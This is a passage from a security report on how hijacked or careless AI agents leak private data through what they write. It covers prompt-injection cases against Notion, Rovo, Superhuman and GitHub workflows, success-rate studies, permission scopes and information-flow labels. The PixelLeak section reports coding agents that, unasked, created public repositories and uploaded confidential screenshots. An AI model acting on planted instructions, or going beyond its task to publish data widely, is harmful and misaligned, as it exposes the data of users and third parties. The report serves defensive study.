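The hiring tracker is hard to classify because the agent only wrote to it. The browser loaded the image, and the attacker collected the data from a server without seeing the page. Checking who could read the tracker would have found nobody suspicious, and blocking the agent's web access would not have helped because the browser made the request.

An earlier attack on Notion is easier to classify as a fetch, because the agent sent the data out with its web search tool. In September 2025, hidden text in a PDF got the agent in Notion 3.0 to leak client data this way (Willison, *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*). Notion responded by requiring users to approve suspicious or model-generated links before an agent opens them (The Decoder, *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak*, 2025). The question in PromptArmor's test looks like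 a similar precaution, but it came after the edit had taken effect.

PromptArmor recommends that Notion stop loading outside images in pages its AI has written unless the user explicitly agrees. It also recommends a strict content security policy, which tells the browser which domains a page may contact. The policy has to account for forwarding, because if Notion's own image server can pass requests on to other sites, an attacker can use an address on that server to get around the policy.

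Link previews in chat apps can cause the same kind of leak. One example is a flaw in the Slack connector that Anthropic no longer maintains. *CVE-2025-34072 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the preview requests to Slack's own bots, so a content security policy in the user's browser would not stop them.

The remedy is to turn the previews off. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) passes on advice from the security researcher Johann Rehberger that an app posting to Slack can do this with two settings in each message. If a connector's developer hard-codes those settings, planted text can't change them, and someone would usually have to click the link for the data to leak. However, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, an agent people can talk to through chat apps, was exposed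 by default when used with Telegram.

### Where attackers have read the data

There are few published cases of an attacker reading stolen data on a shared page. Most documented attacks on workspaces and files sent the data to a server instead.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that planted instructions made Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, leak Confluence documents and Jira tickets through its tool for retrieving web addresses, without anyone approving the action. In another attack, which TechSpot describes as part of AgentFlayer, the attacker shared a document containing hidden instructions. ChatGPT then searched the victim's Google Drive for API keys, which give programs access to online services, and sent them out in a web address rather than through the shared document.

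PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes the closest case. The assistant in Superhuman, an email app, submitted a user's sensitive emails to a Google Form owned by the attacker, who read them in the form's responses.

| Attack | How the data left | Where the attacker read it |
|---|---|---|
| Notion 3.0 | Web search request | Attacker's server |
| Notion AI and the résumé | Image request by the user's browser | Attacker's server |
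| Rovo | Request by the agent's retrieval tool | Attacker's server |
| ChatGPT and Google Drive | Request to a web address containing the keys | Attacker's server |
| Superhuman | Submission to a form | The form's responses |

The contractor's theft of the quotes is therefore an inference from how Notion assigns readers. The inference is fairly safe, because in both Costello's test on ServiceNow and Miggo's on Google Calendar, an agent copied private text into a record that the attacker could open. A leak through the "assignee" field is more speculative, since it also requires a suitable rule in the database and an attacker whom the agent can select as the assignee.

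Few cases are known, perhaps partly because researchers find other attacks easier to test. An attacker needs no ties to a company to have its data sent to a server, but needs a guest account, a colleague's login or a link to read a restricted page. A real theft of this kind would also be hard to spot, because a guest opening a page they have been invited to looks like ordinary use.

With published pages, an attacker needs none of that access. They could browse a company's public Notion site, choose a page and plant instructions telling an agent to add private data to it. If an employee who can edit that page then used the agent, the result would resemble the Pacman leak, with the data appearing on the company's website as soon as Notion updated it.

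## How often attacks on writing agents succeed

Most of the demonstrations described so far, including the one against Claude 4 Opus, show that a leak is possible but not how often an attacker would succeed. Academic researchers and AI developers have measured success rates more systematically, but their figures are hard to compare.

### What a success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent completes the action the attacker wanted. If the goal is to publish a password in a comment, the attack succeeds only when the password appears there. It fails if the agent reads the password but refuses to post it, or if a firewall blocks the agent's attempt to post it.

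An attacker who gets more attempts is more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, since the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
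|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% |

Repeated attacks on an agent are not independent of one another. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have reached 98% by the twentieth. Attacks probably failed nearly every time in some test situations and succeeded quickly in others. With extra safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without extra safeguards.

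An attacker who adapts can do better than one who repeats the same text. Zenity's attacker, for example, used the agent's first replies to find out which files and tools to ask for. A success rate therefore means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker made, how freely they could adapt and what defences were in place.

### Early tests and simulations

Early tests ran agents in simulated applications. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases in four simulated environments. In InjecAgent, another test from 2024, agents using GPT-4 followed 24% of the planted instructions. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge invited the public to try to make an AI email assistant send an unauthorised email.

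Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal further progress. OpenAI has therefore trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to search for new attacks.

A good score in a simulation may not carry over to a real system. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions from AgentDojo, a simulation, with real runs on GitHub for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen attacks worked in the real runs, and AgentDojo predicted only four of them. It also predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. The simulation had no stored credentials for an agent to find and no firewall to stop it. Isbarov and colleagues stress that AgentDojo was not built to model GitHub's automation.

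### Agents in build pipelines

*GitInject* tests agents that run in GitHub Actions without anyone approving the run first. The researchers' software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, plants the attack and lets GitHub start the agent. For attacks that aim to leak data, a program then checks whether the data appears in the repository, for instance in a public comment. The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the coding-agent company Cline. They ran each attack five times.

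In one attack, an issue disguised as a routine diagnostic request got Cline's agent to list the owner's private repositories in a reply visible to anyone who could read the issue. That agent used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model. Similar issues failed to get Anthropic's and Google's agents to post an access token.

Success depended heavily on where the attacker put the text. Coding agents read a project's standing instructions from configuration files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. An outsider can add such a file to a pull request, and the tested workflows loaded it as the owner's instructions even though no maintainer had accepted the change.

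| Model | Successful attacks through a pull request or issue | Successful attacks through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 each | 2 of 2 each |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 each | 2 of 2 each |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

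The table leaves out an attack that only ran up the owner's bill. Of the two configuration-file attacks, only one was a leak: it stole a credential, while the other made the agent overlook a security flaw in the proposed code. The theft of the key for Google's model required a riskier set-up than Google's published workflow. The researchers changed the event that starts the workflow so that secrets would be available when an outsider proposed a change.

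Whether an attack succeeded depended on the platform as well as the model. One attack hid instructions in the error messages of a failed test. It worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but GitHub never started the agent when the attack came from an outsider's account. A pull request that failed to extract a token from Claude's agent on GitHub and GitLab succeeded in all five runs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The researchers suspect, but did not confirm, that the Hugging Face agent gave the pull request's text the same authority as its operator's instructions.

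On GitHub, every attack either worked in all five runs or failed in all five. To check whether this depended on the exact wording, the researchers had a model rephrase two of the attacks ten times for each route. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, all the rephrased configuration files still worked and all the rephrased pull requests still failed. Rewording alone doesn't always help, although it did in Noma's test.

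Five runs are too few to rule out occasional success. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that five failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 43.4%. The models and workflows may also have changed since the tests, because the researchers told GitHub and the three large AI companies about the flaws before publishing them.

### What the countermeasures achieved

The researchers then tested changes to the workflows against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and checked whether the agents could still complete five ordinary review tasks.

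| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked, out of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't save GitHub's access token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including shell commands | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| All three of these changes | 2 | 4 |
| Ignore contributors who are not on a trusted list | 0 | 4 |
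| All four changes | 0 | 3 |

Restricting the agent's tools worked better against data leaks than against attacks overall. Four of the nine attacks stole credentials, and the restriction stopped all four. The five that remained manipulated the agent's review or ran up its bill. Not saving the token on disk caused no tasks to fail, but it did not protect the key for Google's model, which was stored elsewhere.

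The list of trusted contributors stopped all nine attacks because they came from people who were not on it. Like GitHub's lockdown mode, it works by refusing to serve outsiders. Removing Markdown files (the format of the configuration files in the test) also blocks legitimate changes to documentation. This defense may become less effective because developers keep adding other kinds of files that agents take instructions from.

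By September 2026, GitHub's code search found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 that referred to Google's. So such agents are common in public repositories, but the counts don't measure how many run on outsiders' changes without approval.

### Always-on agents with access to Google Workspace

Claw-like agents, named after OpenClaw, run continuously on a user's computer with access to files, passwords and online services. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and two related platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw, each with five models. They placed fake credentials in the agent's files and used a program to search nine kinds of output for them. A simulated Google Workspace, including Gmail, Drive and Calendar, recorded every call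 the agent made.

Across all 406 tasks, attacks succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, depending on the platform and model. Two groups of tasks are most relevant to leaks by writing. In the 100 injection tasks, the agent read a file, email or document containing planted instructions. The 146 data-flow tasks tested whether credentials crossed a boundary they should not have, such as when the agent used a Google service. The table compares OpenClaw with SeClaw, which adds security features.

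| Model | Injection tasks, OpenClaw | Injection tasks, SeClaw | Data-flow tasks, OpenClaw | Data-flow tasks, SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 26% | 68% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 71% | 32% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 23% | 8% | 17% |

SeClaw's defences helped GPT-5.4 a great deal, but the other two models did worse with them. Niu and colleagues attribute part of the decline to how SeClaw sends notifications. On OpenClaw, the model wrote notifications as free text and could leave credentials out. SeClaw uses a tool with a required message field, which some models filled with the real credential.

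These percentages include more than successful theft by outsiders. The data-flow tasks also count credentials that appear in the agent's reply to its own user or in a log on the user's computer, which an attacker may be unable to read. Many data-flow tasks start with a legitimate request from the user and involve no planted instructions. Most of the injection tasks test whether planted text can change a decision or an action, such as reporting that an application was accepted when it was rejected. Only one of the five injection categories also includes an attempt to get credentials out.

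The simulated Google services also can't fully measure leaks by writing, because the record of a call that creates a document shows what the agent wrote but not who could have opened the document in a real company's Drive.

### Agents that operate a computer's screen

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, so it can write in any program a person could use. Ding, Zhai and colleagues tested such agents on 300 tasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (April 2026). In every task, the user's request was harmless, but carrying it out could cause harm. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward a document to someone outside the company, and the document turns out to contain confidential credentials.

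Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 92% of the 25 data-exfiltration tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%. The researchers ran each task three times and counted the attack as successful if any run caused harm. Opus's average rate of harm per run could therefore have been as low as 15%.

Most of the tasks contained no planted instructions, so the study provides little evidence of how often an attacker can hijack an agent. It is mainly relevant to what agents do once a task is under way. The Claude models almost always refused at the first step or not at all, but planted instructions often reach an agent mid-task, when it opens an issue or an email.

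Splitting up the work made the agents less cautious. The researchers selected 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but carried out when another model gave it the work in small steps. When they tested these tasks again, Sonnet caused harm in 28% of them when given the original request and in 79% when given the list of steps. A single step, such as attaching a file, gave it little reason to suspect a problem. Companies that divide work between several agents, as ServiceNow's customers do, may therefore get less protection from a model's training than tests of the model alone suggest.

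### Results from the AI developers

AI developers publish their own results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. They usually report browser use separately from other tool use, because a web page can contain text from anyone, while a coding agent may work in a more restricted environment.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved on its predecessor most clearly in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder, no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. OpenAI's figures cover indirect prompt injection through tools in general, not only a browser.

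| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, August | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, October | 2.87% |

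The GPT-5.6 figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which notes that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real company. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the October result. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules. Planted instructions therefore remain much harder to resist than direct attacks. OpenAI describes its larger GPT-6 Astra model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

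The two companies' results don't show whose models are safer, because the tests differ and the Gray Swan figures allow 15 attempts. Google's results look worse in the academic studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in both *GitInject* and the Claw-like evaluation, followed both configuration files in *GitInject*. In the Claw-like evaluation, planted instructions succeeded against it in 49% to 71% of the injection tasks, depending on the platform.

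No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, which is impressive, but the true success rate could still be as high as 2.9%. That figure comes from the method Isbarov and colleagues used for their five runs, and it assumes the scenarios are representative of what an agent meets on the web. An attacker may also find a technique that Anthropic did not test.

Anthropic had earlier tested Claude's browser extension with an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. The attacker succeeded about 1% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved. The 1% can't be used in the calculation for 100 attempts, because the attacker had probably already made many attempts in each test.

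### Better models and persistent attackers

The developers' results support the view that better models will make successful attacks rare. In *GitInject*, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models also resisted the configuration files that had worked on earlier models. An attacker who can send only one email and can't see the agent's answer is now unlikely to succeed against these models.

Willison objects that an attacker needs to succeed only once. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A low success rate therefore offers less protection the more attempts an attacker can make before somebody stops them.

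Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of being noticed and getting the attacker blocked. The attacker's overall chance of success is then about 9%. If a better model cuts the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 1%. But if nobody notices the failures, the attacker can keep trying until an attempt works, and the better model only makes that take longer. The company also has to block the person, not just the account, because an attacker can open another one.

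Attackers can also make up for a low success rate by targeting many companies. Someone who sends one email to each of 10,000 companies, with a 0.1% chance of success at each, can expect to steal data from about ten of them, while each company sees only one strange email.

The low rates are more reassuring for an agent that reads little outside text and whose user would notice odd behaviour than for an unattended agent that answers anyone who files an issue or opens a ticket. Strangers can test the unattended agent repeatedly and read its replies, so its operator should assume that an attack will eventually succeed and limit what the agent could then publish.

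In *GitInject*, restricting the agent's tools stopped credential leaks without relying on the model to refuse. But it would not have stopped GitLost, because the agent in that attack leaked a private file using only the reading and commenting tools it needed for its job.

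## Why write permissions do not say who will read the result

If an attack on an agent is likely to succeed eventually, its operator has to control what the agent can publish and who can read it. Operators usually rely on a permission scope, the set of actions and objects that an access token allows. A scope can keep an agent out of a repository or stop it from deleting files, but it rarely determines who will read what the agent writes, because that depends on settings outside the token.

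### When a write is safe

A write is safe if everyone who can read the artifact, now or later, may also read every private item that shaped it.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel work for a company that publishes a code library. Ruth and the finance team can access a private repository containing the company's price plans, but Daniel can't. A customer files a public issue about the library, and Ruth asks an agent to handle it.

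| Private material the agent has read | Where it writes | Who can read the result | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The public issue | Everyone | Yes |
| The price plans | The private repository | Ruth and the finance team | Yes |
| The price plans | The public issue | Everyone, including Daniel | No |

Writing about the prices in the public issue would repeat the Pacman leak. Writing about them would still be unsafe if only employees could see the issue, because Daniel is an employee. A rule that lets the agent write only in "internal" places would therefore not protect the prices.

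The people who can read a file can also change over time. Suppose the agent saves its notes on the price plans in a second private repository that only Ruth can open. A month later, Daniel joins that repository to work on something else. He can now read the notes, although nobody has edited them.

As an agent reads more, it has fewer places where it can safely write. Suppose Ruth's agent also reads a hiring plan that she shares with Daniel but not with the finance team. A summary of the prices and the hiring plan is safe only if Ruth alone can read it, because Daniel is not allowed to see the prices and the finance team is not allowed to see the hiring plan.

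In symbols, let Rₜ(a) be the people who can read artifact a at time t, and Aₜ(d) the people who may read item d at that time. If private items d₁ to dₙ shaped the artifact, a write at time t₀ is safe when

Rₜ(a) ⊆ Aₜ(d₁) ∩ … ∩ Aₜ(dₙ) for every t ≥ t₀.

Each further item can shrink the set on the right but never enlarge it.

The condition covers influence as well as copying. If the agent has read the price plans and advises the customer to wait until March before renewing, the customer can guess that prices will fall, even though the agent quoted nothing. An attacker could also ask a series of yes-or-no questions and combine the answers.

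Most companies would find the condition too strict to apply without exceptions. A reply promising a fix in the next release may draw on a private schedule, and Ruth may be allowed to tell customers about it. But someone with authority over the data has to decide that. The agent can't, because a hijacked agent would decide in the attacker's favour.

Checking the condition requires information about what the agent has read, who may read each item, and who can read the destination for as long as the artifact exists. Information-flow labels can carry some of this information with the data, whereas an access token only limits what the agent could have read.

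### What permission scopes cover

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes how a user sets up a fine-grained token. The user picks one owner, either a person or an organisation, and then some or all of that owner's repositories. For each kind of object, such as issues, pull requests or code, the user chooses read, write or, in a few cases, admin access. None of these settings specifies who can read what the agent writes. If the user selects a private repository and a public one and allows writing to issues, the agent can comment in both.

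Write access on GitHub always includes read access. Suppose an agent needs to file a bug report in another team's private repository. A token that lets it do so also lets it read all the other issues there, which an attacker who hijacks the agent could then make it leak.

Apps that a user connects through an approval screen get OAuth tokens, which usually have broader scopes. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the "repo" scope gives full access to public and private repositories. It also covers collaborators, invitations and webhooks, which notify another server when something happens in a repository. An agent with this scope can therefore write to a private repository and also add people who can read it.

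GitHub's "public_repo" scope does specify an audience, because it limits an app to public repositories, where anyone can read the code it writes. This keeps the app out of private repositories, but an agent that also has an email connector could still publish its user's mail in a public one. GitHub lists no scope that limits an app to private repositories.

Slack, Gmail and Notion define permissions in much the same way.

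| Permission | What it allows | What determines the readers |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub: write access to issues | Creating and editing issues in the selected repositories | Each repository's visibility |
| GitHub: "repo" | Reading and changing the user's public and private repositories | Each repository's visibility, and any collaborators the app adds |
| Slack: "chat:write" | Posting messages as the app | The members of the channel or conversation |
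| Gmail: "gmail.send" | Sending email from the user's account | The To, CC and BCC fields |
| Notion: "insert content" | Adding content to pages the user has connected | The pages' sharing settings |

An app whose only Gmail scope is sending can't read the mailbox, which limits what it can leak. But it can still send any data it gets elsewhere to any address.

Even when a permission mentions an audience, such as "public", the word may mean different things in different services. Slack has a separate scope for posting in public channels that an app hasn't joined. A public channel in Slack is open to the workspace's members, while a public repository on GitHub is open to the whole internet. A company that banned its agents from writing anywhere "public" would need a different definition for each service.

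Scopes have this form because they exist to stop an app from doing more than its user wants. According to GitHub's documentation, a token can never give an app more access than the token's owner has. This protects Ruth's repositories from an app she doesn't fully trust, but if she may use two repositories, it doesn't protect the contents of one from the readers of the other.

### Obstacles to permissions based on readers

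A service could offer a permission such as "comment only where every reader is an employee", but it would be hard to define and harder to keep accurate.

Users grant permissions before a task starts, but agents often choose where to write during the task. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to tell whoever reported a certain bug that the company has fixed it. The agent searches and finds the report, which may be in a private repository or a public one. Ruth doesn't know which, so the token she gives the agent has to cover both.

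Write permissions do not specify who will read the result, but a program can look this up just before it writes. In March 2026, GitHub was still planning to add such a check to its own agent system, based on whether a repository was public or private. The limits it described at that time covered the kinds and number of writes an agent could make, such as three pull requests per run.

A check when the agent writes doesn't help if the destination's visibility changes afterwards. Suppose an agent runs in GitHub Actions in a private repository, and its log includes part of a customer's file. The log has the same readers as the repository, so nobody objects. Later, the company publishes the repository as an open-source project. GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* warns that the Actions history and logs then become visible to everyone, along with the code. The person who makes the change must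 confirm that they understand the effects, but they may not know what an agent left in the logs.

Smaller changes can have the same effect. On GitHub, a company can switch a repository from private to "internal", which lets every member of the enterprise read it. Daniel would then gain access without anyone adding him by name. An organisation can allow only its owners to change a repository's visibility, so that fewer people can expose old artifacts by mistake.

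A single object can also have several audiences. A support ticket, for example, can contain both internal notes and public replies. Similarly, GitHub Pages turns files from a repository into a website, and on paid plans the repository can be private while the website is public. If an agent edits a help page in such a repository, only the company's developers can see the file's history, but anyone can read the resulting web page. A program that only looked up the repository's visibility would wrongly treat the edit as private.

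Other software may copy an artifact to new readers. Suppose a webhook sends every new issue in a private repository to a Slack channel, and the company has invited a contractor to that channel. If an agent writes customer data in an issue, GitHub's settings show only employees as readers, but the contractor can read the text in Slack. GitHub can't look up the channel's members, and Slack has no record of what the agent read before it wrote the issue.

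Deleting a comment doesn't delete the copies that notification emails put in people's inboxes. Similarly, if someone forks a public repository, which creates a separate copy, and the owner then makes the original private, GitHub detaches the fork and leaves it public. Text that an agent added to the code before the fork remains available.

Checking every place an agent can write and approving only the safe ones may not prevent leaks, because the agent may be able to create a new place with a wider audience. Coding agents created such places at hundreds of organisations in 2026.

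### PixelLeak

On 29 September 2026, the security company Glow published *PixelLeak*, a study of screenshots that coding agents had uploaded to public GitHub repositories. The study reports more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. Glow doesn't name the organisations, but they include one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI lab and a Fortune 500 travel company.

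The leaks began with ordinary requests from developers, who asked agents to change how some software looked and to include before-and-after screenshots in the pull request for colleagues to review. People could add images to a pull request through a web browser, but the agents used GitHub's command-line program, gh, which could only add text. Some agents therefore put the images in a public repository, where anyone could see them, not just the reviewers.

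At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and uploaded screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team didn't notice, because the repository was outside its GitHub organisation. The images were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

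In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. A company that checked only its own organisation's repositories would have missed those images. Scanners for passwords and keys offered little help because they read only text.

Developers at about a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, a small open-source tool that uploads screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, an agent had found the tool on its own. Heaton (2026) points out in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that gitshot uses a public repository by default and that its documentation warns users about this. At a financial services firm, the images showed an internal console for moving money and a withdrawal screen for a named client. Two screen recordings showed how the console worked.

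At one software company, agents working for several engineers began using the workaround to publish screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a "skill", a file of reusable instructions, and applied it to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model. The researchers asked it to change the colour of a header in a private version of the game Minesweeper and show the result. The agent reasoned that GitHub couldn't display images from a private repository to reviewers, and it cited a requirement that the repository contain only one web page. It then created a separate public repository for the two screenshots.

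The requirement may have made the leak more likely in the laboratory, because it gave the agent a reason not to store the images with the code. Glow says the agent's reasoning is representative of many of the affected organisations, but describes only this test in detail.

The totals are also uncertain. Heaton notes that Glow sells software for controlling agents and hasn't published how it found or counted the images. Glow's post gives the number of repositories as over 900 in its text but over 1,000 in the page's description. According to Heaton, The Hacker News independently counted roughly 130 public repositories made with gitshot and found from the tool's code that uploads are public by default. This supports Glow's explanation of how the images became public, but not the figure of 13,000.

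GitHub had closed the gap in its command-line program before Glow published the study. On 1 September, GitHub (2026) released a version of gh that can attach images and videos directly to issues, pull requests and comments. Coding agents can use it too. It doesn't work with GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines.

The new command removes the agents' main reason for creating public repositories, but they still have permission to do so. GitHub's older tokens can't limit an agent to creating private repositories. BlinkOps' *Create User Repo*, which reproduces GitHub's rules for personal accounts, lists "repo" as the scope an app needs to create a private repository. That scope also lets the app create a public one. GitHub applies the same rule to repositories in an organisation.

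*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Glow's advice that security teams, not individual developers, should decide whether agents may work unattended. Heaton suggests requiring a person's approval before an agent creates a public repository, pushes code to a personal account or makes a private repository public. Each of these actions can give data new readers.

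A similar problem affects tools that build whole apps from a description. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with four such tools, about 5,000 of which (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. Employees without security training could publish an internal tool on the web, often without basic access controls. Unlike in PixelLeak, the employee may have chosen to publish the app without realising who could open it.

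### What PixelLeak means for hijacked agents

No attacker had planted instructions in what the PixelLeak agents read, so the study doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed. It doesn't give the rate of accidental leaks either, because Glow didn't report how many agents showed their screenshots safely. Heaton writes that nothing was stolen, but nobody can rule out that strangers downloaded some of the images while they were public.

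The study does show that agents in real companies could carry out the final step of a leak. Their credentials let them create public repositories and upload internal material, and at least one large company failed to notice. An attacker could hijack such an agent with planted text, instruct it to create a repository with a particular name, and then look for that repository. The attacker would not need to find an existing public page.

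Whether a model would follow that instruction is less certain. A model might refuse a stranger's request to publish a company's screenshots, yet publish them on its own initiative to finish a task for its user. In the laboratory test, the agent used the public repository as a practical way to solve a problem with images. An injection would have to make the upload look equally useful, as Noma's did by presenting its request for a private file as a follow-up to a customer meeting.

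PixelLeak also shows why it is worth checking who can read an artifact even when there is no sign of an attack. A filter for malicious instructions would have found nothing, because there were none. The safe-write condition would have ruled out the uploads, since the public is not allowed to read a utility company's billing records. The condition applies equally whether the agent is hijacked or careless.

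### A token for one repository

Some commenters on the Pacman demonstration argued that the owner should have given the agent a token for a single repository. This works well for many tasks. If the agent can read and write in only one private repository and has no other source of private data, the people who read its output can normally read its sources too. If its only repository is public, the agent has no private data to leak.

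Such a token could also have prevented most of the PixelLeak cases. A fine-grained token works for only one owner's resources, so a token for a company's repositories can't create anything in an employee's personal account. To create a repository in the company's organisation, it would need write permission for "Administration", which an agent doesn't need for ordinary code changes.

But a narrow token works only if the agent has no other credentials. The manufacturer's agent ran on an employee's laptop, where a developer may already have logged in to GitHub with a personal account. If the agent can use that login, a narrow token adds no protection. The token also doesn't limit what the agent can do through a Slack or Gmail connector in the same session.

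A token marked as read-only may also allow some writing. In a discussion on GitHub's community forum, *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, a user reported opening an issue in an organisation's public repository with a token that had only read access to issues. Another user reported the same behaviour with GitHub App tokens. This is probably because GitHub lets any user open issues in public repositories without checking the token's permission, though its documentation lists write access as a requirement for creating issues.

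The user who started the discussion pointed out that a hijacked agent with read-only access to an organisation's private and public repositories could still copy private text into a new public issue. A developer who gave the agent that access might believe that it can't leak anything. It is unclear whether a token limited to one private repository would also allow such a leak. The read-only mode of GitHub's own connector should be safer in this respect, provided the agent has no other way to use the token.

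The main drawback of limiting a token to one repository is that some work involves several, as when an engineer traces a public library's bug in a private product. With separate tokens and sessions, one agent can investigate the private product and another can answer in the public issue. The engineer then has to carry the findings from one to the other and decide what can be made public. This is safe if the engineer is careful, but it leaves the engineer doing part of the work that the agent was supposed to do.

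GitHub's rules also make fine-grained tokens less convenient. Organisation owners can require approval for each one, and until they approve it, the token can read only public material. A user can create at most 50 fine-grained tokens. GitHub suggests that people who need more set up a GitHub App, which takes more work than creating a token.

A fine-grained token can't access several organisations at once, and it can't contribute to a public repository if the user isn't a member of the project. Outside collaborators, such as contractors, can't use one to contribute to the repositories they work on. GitHub plans to remove these limits, but for now these tasks require a classic token. A classic token with the "repo" scope gives access to every repository the user can reach, across all their organisations and their personal account.

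A developer who wants an agent to read a private product and report a bug to somebody else's public project may therefore have to give it the broadest kind of token. This is also the case that most needs a narrow permission, because the agent has both private data and a public place to write it.

Narrow tokens can also make ordinary tasks harder. When GitHub added image attachments to its command-line program, it listed the token a user gets by logging in through the program and the classic token as working with them, but not fine-grained tokens. A developer who had followed GitHub's advice to use fine-grained tokens might have had an agent that still could not attach its screenshots. Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records a change on 23 October that lets GitHub's server decide which GitHub App tokens can attach files.

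The problem remains if Ruth gives her agent two narrow tokens in one session, one for reading the private repository and one for writing in the public one, because the same model uses both. Ruth would want to allow public comments only until the agent has read something private. A token can't express that rule, because its permissions stay the same whatever the agent has read.

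## Labels that track who may read the data

Ruth needs a rule that depends on what her agent has already read. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, can enforce such a rule. A program outside the model labels each piece of data when the agent reads it, passes the label on to anything the agent derives from that data, and compares labels before each write.

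### Secrecy, integrity and the two rules

A secrecy label is a set of tags showing where confidential data came from. In GitHub Next's version, text from a private repository carries a tag with the repository's name, and public text carries none. A summary of two private files carries the tags of both. An integrity label is a set of tags showing how much the data can be trusted. Code that a maintainer has merged has more of these tags than a stranger's comment.

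The agent has both kinds of label as well, and so does every place it can write to. If S stands for a secrecy label and I for an integrity label, the rules are comparisons between sets:

| Action | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads an item | S(item) ⊆ S(agent) | I(item) ⊇ I(agent) |
| The agent writes to a place | S(agent) ⊆ S(place) | I(place) ⊆ I(agent) |

The agent may read an item if it is cleared for all the item's secrecy tags and the item meets the agent's minimum trust level. It may write to a place if the place's label includes all the agent's secrecy tags and the place doesn't require more trust than the agent has.

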